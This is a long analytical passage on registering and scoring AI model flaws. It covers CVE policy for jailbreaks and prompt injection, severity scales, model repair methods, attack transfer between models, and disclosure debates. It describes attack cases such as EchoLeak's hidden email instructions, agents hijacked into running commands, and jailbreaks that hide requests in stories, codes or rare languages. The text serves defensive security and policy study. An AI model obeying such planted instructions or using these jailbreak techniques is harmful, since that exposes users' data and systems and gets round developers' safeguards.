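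NVIDIA would give a model a vulnerability number only if the model had failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property, and if the problem was specific enough to that model that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks both conditions almost always fail. A record that a particular model can be jailbroken would be true of every other model too, and it wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

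The one exception is deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples so that a hidden trigger makes the model misbehave. The poisoned weights are a particular file that people can identify and delete. The CVE Program's rules also allow but don't require numbering authorities (CNAs) to treat products modified to be malicious as vulnerabilities.

The comparison with SQL is imperfect because website developers have a safe way to query a database, but nobody has an equally reliable way to show a language model untrusted text. The CVE rules cover both cases. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each must get its own CVE number if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and all must share one number if there isn't.

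Whether prompt injection should get one CVE number or many depends on whether there is a secure way to use a language model. Designs such as CaMeL and Meta's Rule of Two might count as one, in which case each careless application has its own vulnerability, as NVIDIA says. If they don't count, the model's tendency to obey planted instructions should get a single number. CNAs that are uncertain should number the applications separately, which favours NVIDIA's position for now.

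### Why number a flaw that nobody can repair?

People who want model flaws to be numbered can reply that users need to know about weaknesses they can't repair. The company with the email assistant can't retrain the underlying model, but it could stop the assistant from sending mail unattended if it knew that the model obeyed instructions in attached files. In *No CVE, no problem*, a post for the security company Zafran, Keller advises organisations to expect that some AI flaws will never be patched, to track such flaws in internal registers, and to limit what the model's tools can do. This is sensible advice, but companies that each keep a private list duplicate one another's work.

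Under the CVE rules, CNAs should assign numbers whether or not a fix exists. They even number flaws in products that no longer receive fixes, with the tag "unsupported-when-assigned". The rules also favour assigning a number when people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk.

Some failures are also specific to one release, contrary to what NVIDIA's second question assumes. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. Anthropic then trained a new safeguard classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This flaw has an affected release, a repaired release and a date, much like a flaw in React.

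Anthropic repaired the classifier and left the weights unchanged, so NVIDIA could argue that the flaw was in the surrounding software. But Anthropic's customers buy Claude Fable 5 as a service that includes the classifier, not as a file of weights. CVE records describe products, and the CVE programme has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. NVIDIA would have much less to object to if a record named the service.

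The product in an open-weight model is the weights themselves, which anyone can download. Registering a jailbreak for such a model would be of little use, because someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. It would be more useful to register a severe weakness to prompt injection, since other companies build agents on these models and their customers could be harmed.

### EchoLeak, CWE-1427 and a plain jailbreak

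In 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's mail and documents. A stranger could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot could then leak internal information without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and fixed it on its own servers.

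The case fits NVIDIA's view well. The number belongs to Copilot, not to the language model underneath, and the harm depended on Copilot's access to private documents and on a way to get data out. But the case also shows that a record can be worth publishing even when users have nothing to fix. Microsoft's customers had nothing to install, but a company that used Copilot might still have wanted to check whether anyone had stolen its data.

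The CWE list already contains a type for this kind of weakness, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that means the model can't distinguish users' input from the developer's instructions. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* dates the submission to June 2024 and credits Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian, with material from two people who had submitted descriptions of prompt injection in 2023.

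GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 CVE records of this type in mid-October 2026. Three of them show the range:

| Product | What an attacker could do | Who assigned the number | CVSS score | Repair in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Plant text in an agent's instructions, so that it might run commands in another user's name | GitLab | 7.3 | Three repaired releases |
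| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Run code on the agent's computer without the usual human consent | Amazon | 8.1 or 9.2, depending on the CVSS version | Release 0.8.5 |
| MoviePilot | Run commands on the host computer through instructions planted in web content | VulnCheck, a security company | 8.8 or 8.7, depending on the version | None |

These records show that it is no longer safe to generalise that prompt-injection cases get no CVE number. Keller writes that they typically get none because they concern a system's behaviour and not a discrete defect that someone can patch. The true number of such records is probably higher than 19, since a CNA can file a prompt injection under an older type such as command injection. Still, all three flaws in the table are in products that use a model, and the vendor could repair each one without changing the model. MoviePilot, for example, gave its model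 an unrestricted tool for running commands.

CWE-1427 attributes the weakness to how a product constructs its prompts, which implies that better construction would fix it. But if David C is right that language models can't firmly separate instructions from other text, nearly every product that gives a model untrusted text has this weakness. A CNA still has to decide which of those products have a vulnerability, and in practice the decision seems to depend on what the attacker gains.

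A plain jailbreak, such as persuading a chatbot to write ransomware, leaks no private data, alters none of the company's systems and leaves the service running. NVIDIA summarises CVE policy as requiring a violation of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and by that standard the jailbreak isn't a vulnerability. However, the CVE Program's full definition also covers any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The jailbreak violates the developer's usage policy, but whether a rule against writing ransomware is also a *security* policy is a matter of interpretation. CNAs that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should err on the side of assigning a CVE number.

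Under another rule, however, CNAs should not count getting past a detector as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". In a follow-up to its June post, Anthropic published a detailed list of the hacking tasks that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block, with ransomware near the top. A researcher could argue that this list is an explicit claim, but Anthropic could reply that "ransomware" is a broad category of request, not a specific pattern. If the researcher won, developers would have a reason to say less about what their safeguards are for, because it is harder to show that a safeguard has failed when the claim about it is vague.

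### OpenAI's policy and the CVE working group

OpenAI is a CNA, and its CVE policy covers technical flaws, reported by outsiders, that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, data or distributed software. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses" from the policy and asks people to report them through its safety channels.

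OpenAI's policy is narrow even for ordinary security flaws. The company will generally assign CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to "server-side issues", which it can repair itself. It also excludes misconfigurations and fixes that only add an extra layer of defence. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number, but a similar flaw in ChatGPT would probably not get one if OpenAI could repair it on its own servers. Customers who compared the two companies' CVE records might then mistake OpenAI's different way of counting for evidence that its product was safer.

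CVE rules forbid CNAs from refusing a number solely because of the type of technology, and they give cloud services and artificial intelligence as examples. OpenAI could argue that it has a different reason, which is that users don't need to do anything about a flaw on its servers. That argument works for a flaw that OpenAI repairs quickly, but less well for a jailbreak that stays open for months, because companies that have built products on the model might want to add their own protections in the meantime.

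A researcher who disagrees can take the case to the programme's supervising body if the flaw is already public, or open a dispute if it isn't. Someone who has signed a non-disclosure agreement for a weapons bounty can't easily do either.

The CVE Program formed a working group in August 2024 to advise on which AI flaws should get CVE numbers, according to Keller. That December, a board member called for guidance soon, because outside organisations might otherwise decide CVE's scope for AI (CVE Board, 2024). The group surveyed its members about specific cases, and the results were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Board, 2025). If specialists who meet regularly on the question disagree this much, a company's security staff are unlikely to apply the rules consistently.

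Keller reports the group's early conclusion that a prompt injection should generally not get a number if it only gets past a detector, but can get one if it produces a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data. This distinction helps with many cases. EchoLeak would get a number under it, and the ransomware jailbreak probably wouldn't.

By 1 October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The group told the CVE Board that most issues arise in the applications, not the models, which is close to NVIDIA's position but allows exceptions. The board asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and had not yet chosen between a white paper and a blog post. Several members also supported publishing case studies, which may lead to more consistent decisions than another definition would.

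### When are two prompts one flaw?

A register that accepted jailbreaks would still have to decide which ones to count as separate vulnerabilities. The CVE rules count two problems separately if they are "independently fixable", meaning that someone could repair one without repairing the other. This usually works for code, because a programmer can correct one line without touching another.

Suppose a researcher reports that a model gives a forbidden answer in 40% of attempts when the request is hidden in a story, and in 30% when it is in a rare language. The developer trains the model to refuse the story version, and the rates fall to 2% for stories and 18% for the rare language. Training on the first problem partly fixed the second, so it is hard to say whether the two were independently fixable. If the developer had instead improved a classifier that checks the model's answers, both rates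 might have dropped to 1%, and the two prompts would have looked like a single flaw.

The number of flaws therefore depends partly on the repair, but a register has to assign identifiers before a repair exists. The CVE rules say to use a single number when in doubt, which is a reasonable default. When a fix is incomplete, CNAs may keep the old number or treat what remains as a new vulnerability. A register for AI would need a firmer rule, since almost every fix to a model is incomplete. For example, it could keep the original entry open until the attack's success rate fell below a published threshold.

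Products that share vulnerable code must share a CVE number, so two email assistants built on the same model could appear in one record. Separate numbers should go to products that don't share code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train separate models, so a jailbreak that works on all three companies' models would get three numbers. This makes repairs easier to track, because one company may fix the problem months before another. But a fourth company that wants to know whether its own model is vulnerable would have to notice that the three records describe the same jailbreak.

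The register could solve this with a second identifier for the technique. To decide whether two reports describe the same technique, its staff could run both prompts against a fixed set of models and see whether they succeed and fail on the same ones. This would be better than comparing the wording, because two prompts can look nothing alike and still exploit the same gap in training. But each test would cost money, and the staff would need access to models that their owners may since have withdrawn.

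### Recording a failure that comes and goes

Some conventional flaws are also intermittent. In a "race condition", for example, the attack works only if two events happen in the right order, and may take thousands of attempts. These flaws still get CVE numbers. Under the CVE rules, a CNA needs "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, but the exploit doesn't have to work every time.

The record needs more detail when the failure happens only some of the time. Suppose a researcher gets a forbidden answer in 6 of 50 attempts, a success rate of 12%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 24% (a 95% confidence interval). If it is 12%, a developer who tries the prompt ten times has a 28% chance of seeing no failure.

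To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer needs about

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

independent attempts, where *p* is the success rate. That comes to 24 attempts if *p* is 12%, and 59 if it is 5%. A careful developer would plan for the larger number, which is still cheap when a program can run and grade the attempts.

An entry would therefore need the number of attempts and successes, and how the researcher judged success. It would also need the exact model version, the setting for how random its output is, and whatever else the model could see or use. Keller points out that a model's safety depends on its data, tools and permissions as well as on the prompt. Two testers can correctly report different results from the same prompt if only one of them gave the model a web browser.

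If the developer still can't reproduce the failure, the register's maintainers can keep the report without accepting it. CVE records can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation, and can list a product's status as "unknown" until someone has investigated. Both labels would suit AI flaws, although a register full of permanently disputed entries would be tedious to use.

It is harder to decide how often a failure has to happen before it counts as a flaw. A chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day will produce almost any kind of output at least once. Cattell and Ghosh propose that developers publish the failure rates they promise to stay below. This would give the register a threshold, but only if developers make promises worth testing.

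### What CVSS can't measure

CVSS works fairly well for prompt injections that do conventional damage. GitLab rated its flaw's effect as high on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability, and got a score of 7.3. It could have rated a flaw that didn't involve AI the same way.

CVSS gives a jailbreak a score of 0 if nobody loses private data, control of a system or access to a service, however dangerous the model's answer is. A generous scorer might treat the forbidden answer as a small loss of integrity. An attack that anyone can carry out over the internet, without an account or a victim's help, would then score 5.3 under version 3.1. The score would be the same whether the answer was a rude poem or a working plan for a nerve agent.

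In July 2026, following the Amazon report on Fable 5, security practitioners were debating whether jailbreaks need their own severity score. The US government had responded to the report on 12 June, three days after the model's launch, with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic announced the common scale it was drafting with other companies, citing CVSS as a precedent. It complained that without a standard, developers didn't know which jailbreaks to deal with first and governments didn't know when to act.

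The draft that followed, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points and add up the results:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works for;
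- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

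### Scoring the Amazon bypass

Anthropic tested whether other models could produce the same results that the Amazon researchers had got from Fable 5. Many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating an exploit, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence the capability gain is zero or close to it. A score of zero would make the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks CJS-0, whatever its breadth or other factors.

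That may well be right, since an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that yields what other models offer freely. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and drafted the scale after the event, so a government would want someone independent to repeat the tests. CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong, but their strength is a separate question from how serious this jailbreak was.

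Suppose the researcher's three-company jailbreak gets Fable 5 to write exploits that no other public model can write, against many kinds of software and on the first try. It would score high on capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponisation. It would score 0 for discoverability if she had needed months of specialist work to find it and had told only Anthropic. Posting it on X would raise that to the full score, and the jailbreak's level might rise even though the model hadn't changed. A register using this scale would need to update its severity ratings and date each one.

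Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. Jailbreaking a model into finding the flaw would have helped attackers a great deal in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then, but would not help them today because every scanner detects it.

Because this baseline moves, jailbreaks of Fable 5 become less severe if a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though the world has become more dangerous. The scale measures how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, which helps in deciding what to fix first, but a falling average score wouldn't mean that AI systems were getting safer.

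Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN uses a formula that gives almost the opposite weight to other models. As 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* defines it,

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

where *V* is the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects, *M* is the share of tested models, *R* is the share of forbidden subjects it works for and *F* is the average quality of the successful answers. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* works through a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95 out of 10.

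0DIN gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on every developer's models, but Anthropic's scale may give the same jailbreak a lower score if it yields only what attackers can already get elsewhere. The 0DIN formula has no term for how dangerous the answers are or how often the attack works, so it is a better guide to how many companies need to hear about a jailbreak than to how much harm it could do. Anthropic's scale includes harm and gives lower scores to attacks that need many retries, but it covers only hacking, so it can't be used to rate a jailbreak for biological weapons or a chatbot's bad mental-health advice.

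Neither score accounts for where people use the model. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the Resilient Cyber newsletter's response to Anthropic's June announcement, points out that the same jailbreak is far worse in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It says that software security made the mistake of treating general CVSS scores as a guide to what each organisation should fix first, and that the US government has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a method that considers circumstances such as whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. Companies can adjust any general score for their own circumstances, but most never did so with CVSS, and Resilient Cyber doubts that they will for jailbreaks.

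The newsletter also objects to AI companies maintaining the scale by which others judge their models. Its author would prefer to merge the work with AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities from the security nonprofit OWASP, which was at version 0.8 in mid-2026. He is a founding member of AIVSS, so he has a stake in the outcome, but so does Anthropic, which also has a representative among the founders. A shared register could record more than one score for each flaw, as CVE records do when they give both versions of CVSS. It would also need to describe what the attacker gained and on which system, so that anyone who distrusts the score could work out their own.

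## Can a flaw in a model be fixed, and the fix shared?

A register of AI flaws would be most useful if its entries led to repairs, as React's CVE record did. But repairs to a model are rarely as complete as a software patch, and the quickest ones also tend to take something away from customers.

### Six ways to repair a model

The speeds in this table are rough, and start from the moment the developer understands the flaw.

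| Repair | Speed | Who benefits | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model's instructions | Minutes to hours | Users of that product | The model may also refuse legitimate tasks |
| Retrain a safeguard classifier | Hours to weeks | Everyone who uses the hosted service | It may block more harmless requests |
| Train the model further | Weeks to months | Users of every product that adopts the new version | Other behaviour can change, so the developer has to test it all again |
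| Remove a permission | Minutes to days | Users of that product | They lose a feature |
| Ban an account | Minutes, once someone notices the attack | Everyone that attacker might have harmed | Mistaken bans, and the attacker may open another account |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Everyone the flaw could have harmed | Every customer loses the model |

Suppose the company with the email assistant learns that its model follows instructions in attached files. It can stop the assistant from sending mail unattended that day, though customers lose a feature they paid for. Meanwhile, the model's developer can retrain a classifier to catch such files and add the attack to its next model's training. If the next model resists the attack well enough, the company can restore the feature.

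Developers often fix the classifier first because it is a separate, smaller model. Retraining a large language model takes so much time and money that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, as Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime*.

Banning an attacker leaves the flaw open to others. The developer also has to notice the attack, which usually means keeping records of what customers do. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company required 30-day retention of customer data for that model so that it could study and stop jailbreaks. It conceded that the policy had "real costs" with customers.

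### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Fable 5 also shows that a hosted model can disappear within hours. The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. Willison (2026) ran a script that called the model about once a minute, and the script stopped getting answers at 9:59pm.

A reported flaw in the safeguards led to the suspension, according to Anthropic's two accounts. On 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic said the government had described the evidence only verbally, and that it concerned a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. On 30 June, Anthropic confirmed that the directive had followed the report by Amazon's researchers. It also mentioned the one case in which Fable 5 wrote code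 to demonstrate an exploit, which it had not mentioned in its first statement.

Anthropic complied but objected to the recall of a widely used model over a narrow jailbreak. It argued that if governments applied that standard to everyone, developers could release almost no new models, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this argument, but its factual claim is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's findings. By the end of 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks, which are much more serious than narrow ones, in every system it had tested.

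Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic added the classifier that blocks the reported technique. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It doesn't say how much each change counted towards lifting the controls.

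Getting a classifier to stop blocking harmless requests can take longer than getting it to block harmful ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it couldn't yet separate the dangerous ones from the rest reliably enough. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. Professional researchers in fields such as virology still couldn't use Fable 5 for their work.

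Anthropic later relaxed the hacking safeguards as well. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because people may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. A register would therefore have to record a developer's policy changes as well as its repairs, or readers might think the old flaw had come back.

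### Nobody can recall open weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the file, run it on their own machine and share copies. The developer can release a repaired version, but the old copies keep working. Users need no account that the developer could ban, and they can switch off any classifier that came with the file.

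A register entry could still lead to repairs. A company that has built an email assistant on an open model has good reason to install the new version to protect its customers, as website owners did with React. But someone who downloaded the model to get help with a weapon would want to keep the old one. Developers of open models therefore have to find the worst jailbreaks before release, or accept that some people will be able to use those jailbreaks indefinitely.

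### Repair from a single example

Most jailbreak research up to 2024 looked for a defence that would stop all jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) instead studied how well a developer could defend a model by reacting quickly to the attacks it sees. This seems to be the first direct test of repair from a few examples.

Peng and colleagues gave a defence one or more successful examples of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, which applied the same trick to other forbidden requests. The researchers used these imitations, together with harmless requests, to update the defence in one of five ways. They then tested it on new attacks that used the same strategies and on unfamiliar variants of those strategies. For example, one strategy hid the request in a simple code, and the unfamiliar variant used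 a different code.

Retraining a classifier that screens users' requests worked best. With a single example of each attack strategy, it reduced the attack success rate across three models by an average of 99.6% for familiar attacks and 93.6% for unfamiliar variants. An attack that had worked half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time if it was familiar, or 3.2% if it was an unfamiliar variant.

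With all 1,000 imitations per strategy, attacks on the retrained classifier succeeded about 1.3% of the time across both sets, down from 12% without any. Filters that matched telltale patterns of text did well on familiar attacks but much worse on variants. Peng and colleagues also changed the instructions by adding a reminder after the user's request. The reminder worked better than the retrained classifier when neither used any imitations, but it hardly improved with more.

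The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The increase may be larger on other conversations, because the harmless ones used to train and test the classifier came from the same collection.

The "unfamiliar" variants also all belonged to strategies that the defence had already seen, so the 93.6% is little evidence of how it would perform against a completely new kind of attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which isn't always true. They also warn that rapid response may not be enough if one harmful answer can do serious damage, and that attackers who know how a developer responds may design attacks around that response.

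### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

Piet and colleagues trained a classifier on the first month of a set of jailbreaks and ordinary requests from 2023, then left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. In a stricter test, where it could wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless requests, weekly retraining reduced the misses from 4% to 0.3%. The retraining used the classifier's own earlier verdicts as labels, so nobody had to label new examples by hand.

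This worked because the jailbreaks people shared online changed gradually. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either didn't know about the classifier or didn't try to get around it. That was perhaps reasonable for people copying prompts from a website in 2023, but it would be a poor assumption about a determined attacker now.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that updates itself when it detects an unusual request. Across several kinds of jailbreak, it needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance, and 38 for the hardest kind. But when Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it for *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, it never adapted to two new categories of harmful request, because the requests looked like ordinary text and so didn't trigger an update.

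Ming and colleagues report how the Chinese security company Sangfor repairs a small classifier that it sells to protect other companies' chatbots. Sangfor's staff used to collect examples, label them and retrain the classifier by hand, which took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Since April 2026, language models have written and checked most of the training data. A repair now takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In about two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats by itself. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

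One of these repairs mainly reduced false alarms. The old classifier caught 97.4% of harmful requests that used role-play, but it also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. After the repair, it caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. A developer who measured only missed attacks would not have found this problem.

Several of the authors work at Sangfor. The system handles only single requests or single exchanges, not long conversations, and the tests used fixed sets of attacks. Still, the results are useful evidence that a company can repair a classifier within a day. Anthropic took more than two weeks to return Fable 5 to service, but it had a far more capable model to protect and a government to satisfy.

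Sangfor still has a person confirm each threat before the repair begins. This slows the process a little but makes it harder for attackers to feed the system false examples that train it to block harmless requests or let harmful ones through.

### How to tell whether a repair worked

Suppose a flaw appeared in 2% of runs before the repair. If the repair did nothing, 149 independent runs would have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure, by the formula given earlier for reproducing an intermittent failure. If all 149 runs are clean, the developer can exclude a failure rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence.

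A repair that only cut the rate to 0.5% would still pass the same test 47% of the time. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, the developer would need 2,995 clean runs. A program can easily do that many for a chatbot, but perhaps not for an agent that works for an hour on each task.

If one of the 149 runs fails, the developer can't start again and report only the first clean series. It could decide before testing to allow one failure in 236 runs, which gives the same confidence.

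All these runs repeat the same attack, so they provide no evidence about the same request in different words. The developer could instead use a language model to write rewordings, as Peng and colleagues did to train their defences, and try 149 of them once each. If all of them failed, the average success rate for rewordings of that kind would probably be below 2%. However, an attacker can keep looking for a rewording that works instead of picking one at random.

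An attack that adapts can be much harder to stop. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports tests of two static defences against an attack that revises its approach during the attempt. The attack succeeded 50% of the time against an unprotected agent, and still 39.9% and 35.2% of the time against the two defences. A developer should therefore give a repaired system to red-teamers who know about the repair and have time to work around it.

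The developer also needs to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. Sangfor scores each new version from 0 to 100, counting both missed attacks and false alarms. It releases a version only if that version scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. Anyone who sees a flaw marked "repaired" in a register would want to know about all of these tests, because the word could otherwise mean only that someone tried the old prompt ten times.

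### Does one developer's find help another?

Knowing about an attack on one company's model is more useful to other developers if the attack also works on theirs. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used small open models to search for strings of characters that would make a model comply with forbidden requests. They then tried the strings on commercial models whose insides they couldn't see. The attacks worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attacks before publishing.

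They suspected that the attacks worked so well on OpenAI's models because one of the small models was trained on ChatGPT's answers. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) is consistent with that idea. It compares 20 open-weight models and finds that the more similarly two models represent the same text internally, the more likely the same jailbreaks are to work on both. This is a good reason for a register to record which base model a product uses.

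Those 2023 models are out of date, but attacks still transfer to more recent ones. *JailBound* (2026), from November, describes attacks developed on a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The unchanged attacks worked 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These three targets date from 2025, so the rates for the newest models may differ.

How often an attack transfers also depends on which model it first worked on. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measures how often a prompt injection that hijacks one model on a task also hijacks another. Injections that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model in the test, worked on the others 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on the much weaker DeepSeek-R1. Some of this difference would be expected with any kind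 of attack, since a weak model is vulnerable to most attacks.

If this pattern holds, developers with weaker defences would gain the most from a register, and the best-defended developer would contribute more than it received. It might still want to know about the minority of attacks that work on its model, but its competitors would have more reason to read its findings than it would have to share them.

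The 2026 Gray Swan competition is one example of how attacks are currently shared with developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports attack strategies that worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Contestants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, so this may overstate how well attacks transfer without changes. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, but not those that had worked only on a competitor's closed model. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received all the attacks. The attacks most likely to help a weaker developer may therefore be available only to those two government bodies and the company whose model was attacked.

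### Four things developers could share

An example of the attack is the quickest thing to share. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that one example may be enough for another developer to write imitations of it and retrain its own classifier. That developer can also apply its own rules about what to block. But an attacker could use the example too, so it should go only to developers who need it, perhaps through the coordination centre that Longpre and colleagues propose.

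A finished classifier would save the recipient more work. It reads text, so in principle it can protect any company's model. But it also applies its maker's policies. In one repair, Sangfor trained its classifier to block "territorial-sovereignty misinformation", and a developer in another country might not want to block the same statements. Ming and colleagues also found that classifiers built mainly around English did badly on their mixture of Chinese and English. If a classifier is public, attackers can download it and practise until they get past it.

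Developers could instead share a test. Others could then check their own models for the flaw, but would have to fix it themselves. Ming and colleagues published nine sets of such test prompts. Dziemian and colleagues were more cautious, publishing only their testing software and a small set of attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. They offer to run the full set for people who ask. A developer can then learn how its model performs without having the attacks. Because it can't train on them, a good score is better evidence that the model resists attacks.

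Changes to a product's design are the easiest fixes to share because they don't have to include a working attack. The email company could tell everyone that its assistant now labels calendar invitations as untrusted and asks before writing to a new address. Other companies could copy both measures whichever model they use, and neither measure depends on the wording of the attack that prompted it. But design changes do little for a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon. That flaw usually has to be fixed in the model or its classifier, and the people who build those need to see how the attack works.

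## Does publishing flaws help defenders more than attackers?

Anyone repairing a model needs to see how an attack works, but the same information helps people who want to copy the attack. Locksmiths debated in the 19th century whether to keep the weaknesses of locks within the trade. In computer security, supporters of full disclosure want to publish a flaw's details as early as possible. They argue that customers can't protect themselves from a flaw they haven't heard of, that vendors put off repairs nobody is demanding, and that criminals may already know about it. Most vendors prefer coordinated disclosure, arguing that most users can't do much with the details until a patch exists, while an unskilled attacker can use them at once.

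Ashish Arora and colleagues tested the claim about vendors in 2010, using records of software flaws from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day has an even chance of releasing one within 69 days. If the daily chance were 2.5%, the wait for even odds would fall to about 27 days.

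This is good evidence that publicity puts pressure on vendors, but it doesn't show whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers. If a patch arrives two and a half times as fast, publishing reduces total harm only if daily harm rises by a factor of less than two and a half. A working exploit that anyone can copy could easily increase the number of attackers by more than that. A common compromise is to tell the vendor first and publish after a fixed period, such as Project Zero's 90 days, whether or not a patch exists.

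An embargo is most useful while attackers don't know about the flaw, and in 2026 some maintainers of open-source software began to doubt that they could still assume this. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list discussion, Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for large projects, blames a surge in private reports for more broken embargoes. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw that someone had found with a language model. In the same discussion, Coopersmith (2026) pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of internet name servers who seemed to agree. Bachmeyer (2026) noted that several groups using language models had reported the same bug during one embargo. He concluded that maintainers should refuse embargoes for such bugs and fix them in public, since a criminal might have used the same tool. Fox (2026), in *Responsible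 disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, disagrees, arguing that disclosure still needs a process built on people and trust, however fast AI is.

They were discussing bugs in ordinary software. But automated attackers can also search for jailbreaks, so AI developers may soon have the same reason to doubt that an unpublished flaw will stay secret.

### What changes when the flaw is in a model

Coordinated disclosure works best when the vendor will eventually have a fix. Repairs to a model are rarely complete, so an older CSET brief recommends that disclosures emphasise ways to reduce the danger more than patches. A researcher who promises to publish "after the fix" may never have a clear date. She could instead agree to publish once the attack's success rate falls below a set level or after a fixed time, whichever comes first.

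The timing is harder still if one jailbreak works on several companies' models. Publishing once the first company has fixed its model exposes the other companies' customers, but waiting for the slowest company gives it no reason to hurry. If one of the models has open weights, some copies will stay vulnerable however long the researcher waits.

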